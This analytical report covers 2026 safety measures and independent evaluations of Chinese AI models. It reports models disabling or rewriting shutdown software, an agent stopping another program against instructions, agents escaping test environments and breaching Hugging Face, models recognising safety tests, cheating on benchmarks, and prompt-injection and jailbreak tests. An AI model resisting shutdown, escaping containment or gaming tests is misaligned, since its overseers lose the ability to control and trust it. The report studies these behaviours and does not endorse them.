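Tencent filtered Hy4's training data, the most durable of these measures short of keeping the weights closed. At the model's launch on 4 November, Tencent said it had trained Hy4 on defensive security data. Reuters' *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* (2026) reports that the company filtered out exploit development (writing code that takes advantage of a flaw), reverse engineering, and penetration testing, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. Tencent cited the potential risk from advanced cyber and biological capabilities.

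Hy4's training still included finding software flaws and helping to repair them, according to InternetUA's *Китайські техногіганти «роззброюють» ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. Finding a flaw is also the first step of many attacks, so the filter mainly affects the later steps.

According to the same summary, Tencent's security staff found no sign that Hy4 increased the risk of hacking or could make harmful biological experiments much easier. These results are for the finished model, so to measure the filter's effect, Tencent would need to compare Hy4 with a similar model trained without it. Hy4 Preview, which Tencent released before it announced any filtering, may be such a model.

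Commercial interest explains the filtering almost as well as caution does. Tencent markets Hy4 for office work, finance and game development, where few customers need exploits, and a series of AI-driven cyberattacks had raised concern worldwide. But Tencent also gave up a selling point, since Zhipu had advertised its own high scores on hacking benchmarks that summer.

The time Tencent waits before releasing model weights gives little evidence of a fixed safety procedure. It waited 16 days to release Hy4's weights, but two days for Hy4 flash, a lighter model, and none for the preview, according to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 flash model weights for local deployment* (2026).

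Moonshot also limited the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Tencent och Moonshot AI begränsar hackningsförmågan i öppna AI-modeller* (Techkoll, 2026), which summarises a South China Morning Post article, describes the change as similar to Tencent's and links both to several hacking incidents. Reuters presents Moonshot's change as part of an effort by Chinese and American companies to prevent loss of control. Neither Reuters nor *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) explains how Moonshot limited the capabilities or by how much.

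K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with more post-training, so Moonshot probably made the change at that stage. If Moonshot left out hacking tasks, K3.1 Pro would have gained less skill at them than it otherwise would have. If it trained the model to refuse them, users could reverse the change. In either case, an attacker can still download the original K3, whose weights Moonshot published in July.

The 12 days between K3.1 Pro's launch and the release of its weights are weak evidence of caution. Willison noted at the launch that Moonshot had promised the weights by 4 November, and Moonshot had followed the same routine with K3 in July. Selling access for a few days before competitors can host the model makes commercial sense. A commercial reason for weakening the model is harder to see, unless Moonshot feared that customers or foreign governments would avoid a model known for hacking.

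### Alibaba keeps its strongest model closed

Thorbecke credits Alibaba with adding new guardrails to its latest flagship model and keeping the more powerful version closed. She does not describe the guardrails, give Alibaba's reasons or report any measurement of the guardrails' effect. Closed weights make guardrails more useful because customers cannot remove a filter that runs on Alibaba's servers.

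A commercial motive explains Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen 3.7 Max closed at least as well as a safety motive. Anyone who wants to use a closed Qwen model has to go through Alibaba or one of its partners. Alibaba's reversal earlier in 2026 also fits a commercial motive better. If danger had been the main reason for withholding Qwen 3.7 Max, publishing the newer Qwen 3.8 Max two months later would be odd. Willison cites the analyst Ben Thompson, who thinks a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of open source may have influenced the reversal.

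Alibaba's motive for closing model weights matters for predicting its next release, because a company that closes its models for profit may open them again when that becomes more profitable. The motive may not matter much to an outsider worried about attacks, since closed weights are equally hard to download whatever the reason.

### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu wrote in the *GLM-5.3* model card that this ability then "developed faster than we expected".

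According to the model card, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, up from 77.2% for GLM-5.2. The gain was larger on ExploitBench, which tests the ability to turn real flaws into working attacks, where the score rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that Zhipu had rewarded the model for finding flaws, and that its skill at exploiting them grew more than Zhipu intended.

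Zhipu announced the model on 14 August and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. The release then went through these stages:

| Date in 2026 | What Zhipu did | Who gained access |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Announced the model and a tiered access programme | Selected security partners, in controlled environments |
| By 19 August | Opened the API and added the model to its coding subscription | Paying customers |
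| 28 August | Announced the release of the weights | Anyone, with one licence condition for large hosting companies |

The date of the last stage, the release of the weights, is slightly uncertain. IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Zhipu announced the release on the evening of 28 August. *GLM-5.3*, an analysis by the Italian technology company noze, dates it to 25 August. The files may have appeared on the download site before the announcement.

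The two-week delay for GLM-5.3 was longer than usual for Zhipu, which had published the weights of GLM-5.2 three days after giving subscribers access. This supports its claim that it added time for a safety assessment. The delay also gave Zhipu two weeks of exclusive API sales, but at the old price this was a modest benefit. The publicity may have been worth more, since calling a model too dangerous to release immediately also advertises its capabilities.

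It is less clear whether the assessment could have stopped the release. On 19 August, 凤凰网科技's *智谱GLM-5.3上线* (2026) was already reporting that the weights would come out on Friday of the following week. Zhipu has not published a safety framework, so outsiders do not know which result would have delayed the release. News reports of the release do not compare the model's safeguards before and after the assessment. Zhipu acknowledged that it could not control how people used or modified the model once the weights were public.

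#### The unrepaired flaws

Zhipu's own search for vulnerabilities is the best argument for a longer delay. Zhipu found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, working with Tsinghua University, the security company Qi An-Xin, Tencent's Xuanwu security team and others. In *不卷万亿参数，智谱GLM-5.3侧重编程能力与网络安全*, 吕 (2026) reports that 1,097 of these were of medium or high severity, and that Zhipu was submitting the flaws to China's national vulnerability databases so that developers could fix them.

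When Zhipu announced GLM-5.3, it had disclosed only 53 of the flaws and was keeping the other 2,383 secret, according to news.baeke.info (2026). Two weeks is very little time to repair so many. If Zhipu's models could find these flaws, other people could use the downloaded weights to find many of them again, but they could also find and repair flaws that Zhipu had missed.

Zhipu also appears to have published the weights of GLM-5.3-Flash, which is less than half the size of the larger model, while it was still assessing the larger one. DeepLearning.AI describes Flash's weights as already available and the larger model's as still to come. The two-week delay did not cover the whole GLM-5.3 family, though a smaller model may be much worse at hacking.

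#### The licence condition

The licence lets almost anyone use, modify and sell GLM-5.3, but a company that offers the model to others as a hosted service must first pass a security review if it and its affiliates have combined revenue above $10 billion over any twelve months. Zhipu decides what the review covers. The review requirement does not apply to Flash.

This requirement is poorly targeted as a safety measure, because it covers the largest cloud companies, which usually have security teams, and exempts small hosts that may have none. A commercial motive would explain it better, since the requirement gives Zhipu some control over the competitors best able to undercut its API. But if Zhipu mainly wanted to protect its sales, it could have asked for much more. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires a separate agreement from hosting companies with revenue of only $20 million, a threshold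 500 times lower than Zhipu's.

### The argument over open weights

Critics of open weights point out that a developer cannot recall them. By 2 September, noze had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3 and 441,348 of Flash. The critics' other main objection is that users can remove the safeguards. When GLM-5.2 came out, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) contrasted it with Claude and ChatGPT on this point.

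The size of these models offers only limited protection, since criminals may not need to run them on their own computers. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe expects sellers in an underground market to host such models and rent them out, much as criminals already trade malware and stolen passwords.

Some critics also have a commercial interest. In a post on 17 August that linked to GLM-5.3's launch page, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with advanced cyber skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI and Anthropic both compete with Zhipu, but the technical point about removable safeguards is still correct.

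#### The Hugging Face breach

Defenders of open weights can cite a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs the main download site for open models. Hugging Face said it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the breach after guardrails on American frontier models blocked its requests for help. Wei (2026) concludes in *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* that closed models are not inherently safer.

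The incident supports that conclusion in two ways. OpenAI's agents did damage without anyone downloading their weights, so keeping a model closed does not prevent accidents inside the company. The guardrails also failed to distinguish a victim investigating an attack from someone planning one. Developers could reduce this problem by approving defenders in advance, but that would help only those who had applied before they needed access.

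Tencent had a milder problem of the first kind. InternetUA reports that in October the company disclosed that agents it was using to test other companies' models had unexpectedly searched for information on Amap, Alibaba's map service. The agents were connected to Tencent's cloud business. No decision about releasing weights would have prevented the searches. Tencent found no evidence of deliberate targeting and promised to control agents' internet access more tightly.

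#### Scrutiny and concentrated power

Open weights also allow outside scrutiny. Researchers can run tests that the developer never considered, without asking permission, and others can repeat those tests on exactly the same model. However, most of this scrutiny begins after the release, too late to prevent it. Sharing the weights privately with several outside teams before release would bring some of the same benefits, though the developer would choose who took part.

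The argument that open release keeps power from concentrating is harder to answer. If every strong model were closed, a few companies and the governments that regulate them would decide who could use one. In June 2026, for example, the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. An organisation outside the United States may reasonably prefer a model that no foreign company or government can switch off. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) adds that OpenAI and Anthropic now face cheaper competition from models that customers can host and adapt themselves. But a developer that gives up control over who uses its model also can't keep it from criminals.

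#### How dangerous the open models are

Much of the disagreement depends on what open models add to the tools attackers already have. DeepLearning.AI suggests that the threat may be overstated. It cites a July test by the American and British government institutes, in which Kimi K3 did not run code of its choice on any of 41 ExploitBench tasks. The most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, did so on an average of 20 tasks.

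In September, Anthropic's testers reported that GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4% of their trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview and none for GLM-5.2. Anyone who defends open release on the grounds that open models are weak therefore needs new evidence for each model.

Because a developer can end a delay at any time but cannot take back published weights, it has reason to wait when the danger is uncertain. However, waiting leaves defenders who need the model without it, even if they cannot get a closed one.

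Beijing has not settled the question of open release either. Webster notes that Xi's July speech encouraged open source but also called for AI to remain secure and controllable. Policy analysts warned the same month that tighter rules might be imminent (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*).

### Access to the strongest Western models

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models closed. As of August 2026, both also required organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting software flaws, according to DeepLearning.AI. The registration requirement is meant to last, whereas Zhipu limited GLM-5.3 to selected partners for at most five days and to its own services for about two weeks.

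Registration lets a developer offer different levels of protection to different customers. In June, for instance, OpenAI made its specialised model GPT-5.5-Cyber more permissive and more capable. Hosting the model also lets the developer add protection later. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reported that models could do some military and intelligence tasks that had previously required scarce experts, and used this result to argue for safety measures on the company's platform, including a new classifier.

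The Western approach also has drawbacks. Saxe complains that it denied defenders access to Anthropic's Mythos while attackers could download GLM-5.2. Both countries have exceptions, since Amazon publishes the weights of Ergo and Alibaba does not publish those of Qwen4-Max. But Ergo is well behind the best American models, whereas Moonshot and Zhipu have published the weights of their flagships.

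## What independent tests of the models found

Outside testers of Chinese models have different relationships with the developers, which affects who pays for the work, what the testers can examine and who could stop them from publishing. DeepSeek hired Concordia AI, based in Beijing, to assess one of its models. Fangcun AI, also based in Beijing, tested a newer DeepSeek model on its own initiative. The US government has tested models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, once jointly with the British government.

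These evaluators largely agree that the models are less capable than the best American ones at dangerous tasks. Their findings on safeguards vary more, partly because they tested different models and only some evaluators added protection around the model.

### The assessment DeepSeek paid for

Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers the version of V4 Pro that DeepSeek released in August. Concordia and DeepSeek agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the outcome. Concordia designed the tests, ran them and interpreted the results, and DeepSeek could not review, revise or veto the findings. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*, quotes Cheng Yuan, who co-wrote the report and calls the independence of third parties "key" to trust in such results.

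These terms rule out the most obvious ways a client could influence a report. But DeepSeek still chose the evaluator, and Concordia AI sells AI safety consulting, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with developers that might hire it again. Accountants paid by the companies they audit have the same conflict of interest. Several of the findings are unflattering to DeepSeek, which suggests that the conflict had little effect on the report.

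The commission seems to have helped Concordia more with funding than with access. Concordia based its conclusions on black-box testing through an API, in which testers send requests and read the replies. Another group with enough money could do much the same without DeepSeek's help. Black-box testing also doesn't show what DeepSeek's staff had found before the release.

#### Capabilities

The 84-page report contains 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measure what the model can do, 13 measure how it tends to behave, and seven measure how well its safeguards resist attacks. The evaluations cover cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The testers compared the model with the April version of V4 Pro and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

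Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best closed and open-weight models in all five areas. Concordia was most concerned about misuse in cyberattacks and biology. V4 Pro can help someone find and exploit software flaws, which lowers the skill an attacker needs, but it cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target on its own. In biology, it beat human baselines on some tests and may give people knowledge they would otherwise lack, for example when a laboratory procedure fails. Le Monde Informatique notes that these findings do not establish that it could help with every stage of developing a weapon.

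In tests of manipulation, V4 Pro's attempts to influence people covertly were easier to spot than the April version's. It was also much more likely than that version to avoid persuading people on harmful topics, but still clearly less likely to do so than the other models.

If DeepSeek had applied its December policy to these results, V4 Pro would have been in the lowest tier, L1, in every area, and would not have needed the ethics committee's approval. Concordia AI warns, however, that weaker dangerous capabilities do not necessarily mean lower risk once people use the model.

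The tiers make sense for a skilled attacker, who can choose the strongest open model. But someone who already uses DeepSeek for other work may ask it for help with a scam or an attack, in which case its safeguards matter more than its tier.

#### Safeguards

The August version was much safer than the April one in ordinary use. Under jailbreak attacks that the testers adapted to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the risk area. Guardrails (additional protection around the model) improved its resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. In the area where they helped least, the guardrails therefore restored less than half of the lost points.

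With guardrails on, V4 Pro was at least as safe as comparable open-weight models. The comparison unfairly favors DeepSeek if the other models ran without guardrails, and it does not apply to V4 Pro's downloaded weights on their own. According to Stan, the American research group FAR.AI called the model's built-in safeguards brittle across high-risk areas in an earlier test.

The loss-of-control tests found that V4 Pro had a limited ability to copy itself, improve itself or act secretly over long periods. But to avoid being switched off, it rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them.

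#### A model DeepSeek had already replaced

DeepSeek had stopped serving V4 Pro by the time the report came out on 25 November. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash转正，模型价格战继续* (刘, 2026) reported that DeepSeek would send all V4 Pro requests to its newer V4.1 Flash from 14 September until a V4.1 Pro was ready. The assessment is still relevant to anyone who runs the downloaded weights or uses them through another host.

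Concordia's conclusion that V4 Pro was below the frontier in cyberattacks may be less relevant to DeepSeek's own customers, and it cannot be assumed to apply to the model's successor, V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's published results put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro overall, and V4.1 Flash scored highest of the models DeepSeek compared on CyberGym, a cybersecurity test.

### Tests without an invitation

Fangcun AI tested V4.1-Flash-1017, the version of that successor that DeepSeek released on 17 October. Fangcun describes itself as an independent evaluator, and its core members come from Tsinghua University. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), Fangcun received no funding, free computing resources or special access from DeepSeek and used the public API. It ran 34 evaluations of whether an AI agent based on the model would go beyond a user's instructions,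 evade human oversight or improperly influence people.

Testing without an invitation is faster. Fangcun finished testing on 25 October, eight days after the release, while Concordia's report on V4 Pro took more than three months to appear. But an uninvited evaluator sees only what any customer sees, and the developer has no duty to respond. DeepSeek did not immediately answer a request for comment on Fangcun's results.

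Fangcun is independent of DeepSeek but has ties to the industry. Stan reports that Tencent worked with Fangcun and another safety firm, Alice, to test Hy4 before its release in November. Tencent competes with DeepSeek but was also the largest outside investor in DeepSeek's first funding round, putting in about 10 billion yuan, according to 刘. These interests conflict, but there is no evidence that either affected Fangcun's results.

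#### What 39% and 2% show

Fangcun found that V4.1 Flash did better than earlier V4 models in several safety tests, including scenarios about blackmail and access to dangerous tools. In 39% of tests where the model was warned of imminent shutdown, it disabled the software meant to shut it down. The rate fell to 2% when the testers explicitly told it to allow shutdown.

The model might disable the shutdown software because it is trying to finish its task and the software is an obstacle, like a full disk, or because it has something like a preference for staying on. The drop from 39% to 2% fits the first explanation better, since one sentence of instruction should make little difference to a model with a strong preference for staying on. Fangcun's researchers also think that the model's "drive to finish the job can still override caution".

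This makes the result less sinister but still worrying. An operator cannot foresee every situation in which an agent will have to stop, and a safe agent would leave the shutdown software alone unless someone told it otherwise. The remaining 2% also matters. If real use resembled the tests, a company that gave 10,000 agents the instruction and warned them of an imminent shutdown could expect about 200 to interfere.

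Explicit instructions do not always work. In another of Fangcun's tests, V4.1 Flash stopped another AI agent's program to free up memory during a long task, although the testers had told it not to interfere with that program. The 2% figure is therefore a good reason to add a shutdown instruction to every agent, which takes almost no effort, but not a reason to rely on instructions alone.

Concordia AI's 40% for V4 Pro is almost the same as Fangcun's 39%, but this may be a coincidence, because the groups tested different models and may not have used the same scenarios. Each group found a measure that reduced the behaviour without eliminating it.

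#### When an agent ought to stop

The philosophical paper *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) distinguishes the claim that some AI systems resist shutdown in some situations from the much stronger claim that future systems will probably do so when their actions would lead to an existential catastrophe. Fangcun's result supports the first claim for one model but provides little evidence about the second, since the model nearly always complied once the instruction was clear.

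The paper also questions whether resisting shutdown is always undesirable. An agent that stopped for any message containing the word "shutdown" would be easy to sabotage, because a stranger could put the word in an email the agent reads. A bare warning, like the one Fangcun used, doesn't show whether anyone with authority wants the agent to stop.

*ShutdownMod* (2026) describes a test that removes this ambiguity. The researchers took recordings of agents working on ordinary tasks, inserted a shutdown request partway through and gave the agent a way to check its digital signature. An agent that carries on after confirming the signature has disobeyed an authorised order, which is a clearer failure than disabling software after a vague warning. The researchers tested seven models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K3 and a small model from Alibaba, Qwen 3.8 27B.

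#### Continuous monitoring

Unsolicited reports like Fangcun's and Shanghai AI Laboratory's go out of date quickly. Concordia AI runs a Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which it describes as the first in China by a third party. The platform uses benchmarks, red-teaming and data analysis to track the risks of misuse and loss of control across frontier models. Repeating the same tests on each new model can reveal a decline in safety that a report on one model can't show. However, Concordia is rating the models of companies that may later hire it.

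### Tests by the American and British governments

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, can test closed American models with their outer safeguards switched off, which private evaluators can rarely do. This lets it compare what a Chinese model can do with what the best American models can do without those safeguards. It made this comparison in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It did not need Zhipu's cooperation to test GLM-5.2, because it could download the model's weights and run them on its own servers.

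#### GLM-5.2's capabilities

| Test (score in %) | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning known flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| Hard capture-the-flag challenges | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| Fixing real software problems (SWE-Bench Verified) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
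| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| School competition mathematics (OTIS AIME 2025) | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

GLM-5.2 did about as well as the American models on the science and mathematics tests, but those tests are now too easy to separate the models. The gap was much larger in cybersecurity and on PortBench, whose questions CAISI has kept private, so no developer can have trained on them. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2's capability between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on a software test that CAISI developed, it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6.

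To combine 15 benchmarks into one measure, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for tests of people. Each model *i* gets an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The method assumes that the model answers correctly with probability

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

A model has an even chance of solving a question whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's charts, an extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves half the questions of a given difficulty, a model rated 400 points higher should solve about 91% of them.

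By this measure, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025. In cybersecurity, which CAISI calculated separately, it was level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026. That puts Zhipu roughly six months behind overall and four months behind in cybersecurity. Epoch AI's autumn figures show the opposite pattern, with open-weight models further behind in cybersecurity than in general. The two groups tested different models with different tests, so a difference of a few months between their estimates is unsurprising.

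#### GLM-5.2's security and safeguards

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 when it worked as an agent, by hiding instructions in material it read, such as an email or a calendar entry. None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 withstood more attempts than the other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones. This second test was harder, but it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the instructions.

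Zhipu's safeguards against misuse were uneven. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused in ten longer tasks that required it to develop working exploits. The likely reason is that only the first set stated a malicious purpose, so the safeguards here seem to depend on attackers revealing their intent. A model that refused every exploit task would also block defenders' work, as American guardrails did after the Hugging Face breach.

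GLM-5.2 answered fewer sensitive biology questions than the other Chinese models tested, but far more than the American ones. The test measured whether a model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answer was accurate, so a detailed but wrong answer counted against the model. Publicly known jailbreaks often made GLM-5.2's answers less detailed in both biology and cybersecurity.

The safeguards comparison puts GLM-5.2 at a disadvantage. The American models had all the protection that public customers get, including separate filters, while GLM-5.2 had only what is built into its weights. CAISI did not test Zhipu's own API, where extra filters might have changed the result. The comparison is fair for someone choosing between a closed American service and a copy of GLM-5.2 on their own computers, but less fair as a judgment of Zhipu's service. However, CAISI tried only prompts,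 and people who remove the model's refusals from a downloaded copy would get more help than CAISI's figures suggest.

#### Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro

The British institute AISI joined CAISI in July 2026 to test Moonshot's Kimi K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, describes the results as preliminary and based on a small set of benchmarks. K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

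The difference between K3 and the American models is so large that it probably reflects a real gap, but the comparison has weaknesses. The American models ran without their outer safeguards. As TechInformed explains, K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so their overall estimate of its cyber ability depends on ExploitBench alone. The American models are also unnamed, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison exactly. CAICT's anonymous results have the same problem.

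K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or offensive operations during the tests. Weak safeguards matter less in a weak model, but K3 was more dangerous than its score implied. In August the American security firm Frontier Security found that K3 had broken out of a British government environment for cyber testing. The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026) reports the finding and mentions similar incidents with models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Such escapes are therefore a problem for testers everywhere, and have more to do with agents and test environments than with Moonshot in particular.

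CAISI tested the April version of DeepSeek V4 Pro in May and put the American lead over Chinese developers at roughly eight months. It had earlier found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model when it came out in November 2025 but still lagged behind the leading American models.

#### A rival government as the judge

Chinese developers have good reason to distrust these reports. The US government has told CAISI to assess "adversary AI systems" and foreign influence through them, and CAISI is part of an agency that works to advance American leadership in AI. People who want to hold China back also use CAISI's findings. For example, an article in Just Security cites five CAISI reports on Chinese models to support direct American action to "degrade China's AI developers".

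Several things still suggest that CAISI's measurements are sound. CAISI reproduced some of Zhipu's and DeepSeek's own benchmark results before relying on its installations of their models. For the mathematics tests, it used a prompt that Zhipu recommends, which raised GLM-5.2's scores by 5–10%. An evaluator that wanted GLM-5.2 to look weak would have left the prompt out. CAISI's ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2, 21.4%, was also close to the 24.4% that Zhipu later published.

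CAISI also said that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release, and that it was more resistant to hijacking than its open rivals. Some of CAISI's criticisms match those of Concordia, a Chinese group that DeepSeek paid. Both found safeguards that attackers could get past, and both had particular concerns about cyberattacks and biology.

The objection is stronger when applied to CAISI's choice of questions. A government can report every score correctly and still mislead readers by choosing which models, risks and comparisons to publish. CAISI's tests of hijacking and of cyber and biological safeguards use private questions, so Zhipu cannot check how the centre selected them or graded the answers. Policymakers may also receive a less nuanced version of the findings. The article in Just Security describes Chinese safeguards as "consistently weak", whereas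 CAISI summarised its results for GLM-5.2 as "mixed".

It makes sense to rely most on results that others can repeat on the downloaded weights, and less on broad comparisons between China and the United States. Chinese institutes could run the same public benchmarks on American models through an API, but unlike CAISI, they could not switch off those models' safeguards.

### Evaluation awareness

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way when tested as it does with a real user. Neo Research, a laboratory in Singapore, found in June 2026 that this assumption is often doubtful. It used a version of an Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation that threatens its goals or continued operation. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 60% for evaluation awareness (recognizing that it is being tested), Zhipu's GLM-5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%, according to The Next Web's *Chinese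 AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

American models have the same problem. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored nearly 80%, the highest of any model tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level within a few months, as their general abilities improved. Neo Research attributes DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so a low score does not show that a model is honest. Evaluation awareness will probably rise with the next models unless developers find a way to prevent it.

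A model can recognise a test without acting differently because of it. DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning text that a scenario was probably fictional, but it did not consistently act on this. A model could also recognise a test without writing anything about it, and a researcher who relies on the reasoning text would miss that recognition.

#### The effect on measured behaviour

Awareness of being tested can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two models each resist shutdown in 40% of the cases they believe to be real and 10% of those they recognise as tests. If the first recognises 60% of tests, its measured rate of resistance is 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 10% = 22%. If the second recognises only 17%, its measured rate is about 35%. The first model would look much safer, although the two would behave identically with real users.

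The percentages for resistance are invented, but 60% and 17% are the actual scores of Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Rankings of Chinese models by their behaviour in such scenarios may therefore partly reflect how well the models notice a test. The same goes for comparisons with American models, some of which notice tests even more often.

According to AsiaOne, Fangcun observed that V4.1 Flash often appeared to know it was being evaluated, and warned that the model might act differently in normal use. The model's 39% result in Fangcun's test could therefore be wrong in either direction. It could be too high if the model disabled the shutdown software because it thought the scenario was fictional, or too low if the model behaved better because it knew it was being tested.

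Concordia AI checked its logs for test awareness and found it frequently in its tests of shutdown resistance and of misbehaviour by agents. It advises caution with those results, which include the 40% and 12% figures. The explicit instruction in Fangcun's second test might also have made the test's purpose more obvious. That could account for part of the drop from 39% to 2%, in which case the instruction might work less well with real users than it did in the test.

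#### Capability and safeguard tests

A model's awareness that it is being tested distorts capability tests less. A model cannot exploit a flaw unless it knows how, so a high score is good evidence of ability whether or not the model noticed the test. A low score is weaker evidence, since the model might have held back on purpose. But CAISI's figures for GLM-5.2 and K3 fit a pattern in which Chinese models are some months behind, and a lag in ability is a simpler explanation for them than deliberate failure.

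Cheating can inflate a model's capability scores. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro sometimes searched directly for answers or exploited weaknesses in the test environment instead of solving the problem, although it found few cases where this gave the model an exact shortcut.

In tests of safeguards too, a failure is stronger evidence than a success, because a model that gives harmful help has done so whether or not it detected the test. Neo Research found that a jailbreak that had been public for three years worked on V4 Pro but not on Kimi K2.6 or Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Max. V4 Pro's failure is solid evidence of a weakness, but the other two models' success is weaker evidence of good safeguards, because they could have recognised such a well-known attack without being able to resist a new one.

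Evaluators can make their tests harder for models to recognise. *ShutdownMod* helps by placing the request in the middle of an ordinary task rather than in an invented story about an AI under threat. Its method is also harder to prepare for than a fixed set of scenarios, which developers may include in their training data, deliberately or not. But someone still has to compare the results with what agents do in real use, and only the companies that run the models can see much of that.

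## Explanations for the difference in published safety work

Outside tests can show how a released model behaves, but not why its developer published so little about it. Some possible explanations, such as a shortage of computing power, are reasons a company might never have run a dangerous-capability evaluation. Others, such as customers not asking for results, explain only why it might not have published them.

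No source measures exactly how much less Chinese developers publish about safety than Western ones. The clearest sign of a difference is that none of the Seoul signatories that had published a safety framework by December 2025 was a Chinese company.

### Safety as compliance

*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo et al., 2026) describes conversations at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Alvin Wang Graylin, a fellow of the Asia Society, which published the report, concluded that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a duty to the state rather than as their own research priority. Developers follow the rules and already find them burdensome. People close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and control of information.

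Since Chinese rules on chatbots mainly concern prohibited content, a company with this attitude would test for such content, give the results to the regulator and do nothing more. Lee (2026), in *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, also argues that developers worry more about breaking the rules on politically sensitive content, which could endanger their future business, than about a later model crossing a capability threshold.

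The security services have similar priorities. Lee, who works for an American think tank, cites a September 2026 essay by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen listed political security first among six categories of AI risk, warning that a convincing fake video of a senior leader could cause unrest. Other parts of the government want companies to move fast. They aim to have more than 70% of the country using AI agents and similar products by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. Neither priority gives a developer much reason to test whether its model can break into a network.

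However, compliance cannot explain the voluntary work. No Chinese rule required Zhipu to sign the Seoul commitments in 2024 or Moonshot to publish its red-teaming of Kimi K2 in 2025. Paul Triolo, who attended the same conference as Graylin, also saw a large change in Chinese thinking about safety since the year before. His best examples are research institutes, especially Shanghai AI Laboratory, which he says treats safety as an engineering problem throughout a model's development. His account is compatible with what Graylin heard about the companies. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could demand access to a company's model before release.

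### The review of 102 texts

SemiAnalysis also reviewed 102 texts by Chinese experts and officials. Frontier or loss-of-control risks appear in 86% of the texts by technical scientists but only 23% of those by serving officials. This supports the compliance explanation, because a company that follows officials' guidance would hear much less about these risks than one that listens to scientists.

The difference is too large for a few texts to explain, unless one of the groups was very small. If officials had written 30 of the texts, 23% would be about seven. Counting three more would raise the share to 33%, still far below 86%.

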